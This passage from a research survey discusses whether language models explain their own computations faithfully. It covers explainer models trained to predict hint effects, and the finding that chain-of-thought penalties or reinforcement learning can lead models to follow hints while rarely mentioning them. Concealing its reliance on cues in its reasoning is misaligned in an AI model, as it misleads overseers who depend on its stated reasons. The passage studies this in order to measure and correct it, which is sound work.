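
If models don't describe their own computation reliably, it may be possible to teach them to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025; not the Li who proposed SEKA) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using measurements of a model as the target text for training. In one experiment, they added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answer changed when they removed it. They then trained an explainer model to say whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. The explainer can then give an attribution in words for a new question without anyone running the removal test on it.

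| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Whole statement correct | Answer without the hint correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half. Training on a few tens of thousands of examples or fewer corrected this, and worked much better when the explainer started as a copy of the model it was explaining. Li and colleagues found the same advantage when explainers predicted the effect of changing a model's internal activations. The copy of Qwen3-8B was right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for Llama.

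They interpret the advantage as privileged access to the model's internals. For the hints, the explanation may be simpler. A copy of Qwen3-8B tends to answer questions as Qwen3-8B does, so it could work out its own answer without the hint and report any difference. This would still be a useful ability, but it is closer to repeating the experiment than to observing a computation. The method's practical value is also limited, because anyone with access to the model can get the exact result by running it once more without the hint.

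It is also unclear how far the skill extends. The hints had one fixed form, the reports followed a template, and Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question. Madsen and colleagues had earlier proposed a stricter test, which would train a model on one kind of explanation and measure whether other kinds become more faithful. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from trained models misled strong predictors, which is a reason not to assume that they would. Still, this training rewards a model for matching a measurement, whereas a person who grades explanations by how convincing they sound rewards plausibility.

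### When faithfulness is needed

An explanation can improve a model's accuracy without being faithful to the model. In Bhan and colleagues' prompts, keywords that Mistral listed worked as well as keywords from DeepLift, and in Krishna and colleagues' ablation, the most faithful attributions didn't produce the best prompt. Human highlights and rationales sometimes help a model learn, even though they don't describe a model. To improve accuracy, an explanation needs to contain something useful about the task, and measuring accuracy tests whether it does.

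Correcting a model's reasons is different because the correction acts on a description of what the model currently does. If that description is an unfaithful attribution map, training can improve the map without changing what the model relies on, as happened with the penalty on last-layer attention. Such training compares the attribution with a human highlight, which only has to be right about the task, but the attribution has to be faithful to the model.

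Rewarding a model for what its written rationale contains can likewise make the rationale less informative. If a developer penalizes every chain of thought that mentions the professor's opinion, the model could stop mentioning the opinion but still follow it. Rewarding only the answer doesn't guarantee a faithful rationale either. Young recounts that in Anthropic's 2025 study, when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

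Young's results show why a model's reliance on cues and its reporting of them need to be measured separately. Seed-1.6-Flash followed the cues in 22.4 percent of runs on average, and its chains of thought acknowledged them in 39.7 percent of the cases where they had an effect. Qwen3.5-27B followed them in 44.6 percent of runs and acknowledged them in 68.3 percent of cases. Both models were therefore influenced without acknowledging it in roughly 14 percent of runs. Someone who judged the models by their acknowledgements would prefer Qwen, although it was much easier to mislead. To find out whether training has corrected a model's reasons, a developer has to change the cue and see whether the answer still follows it.
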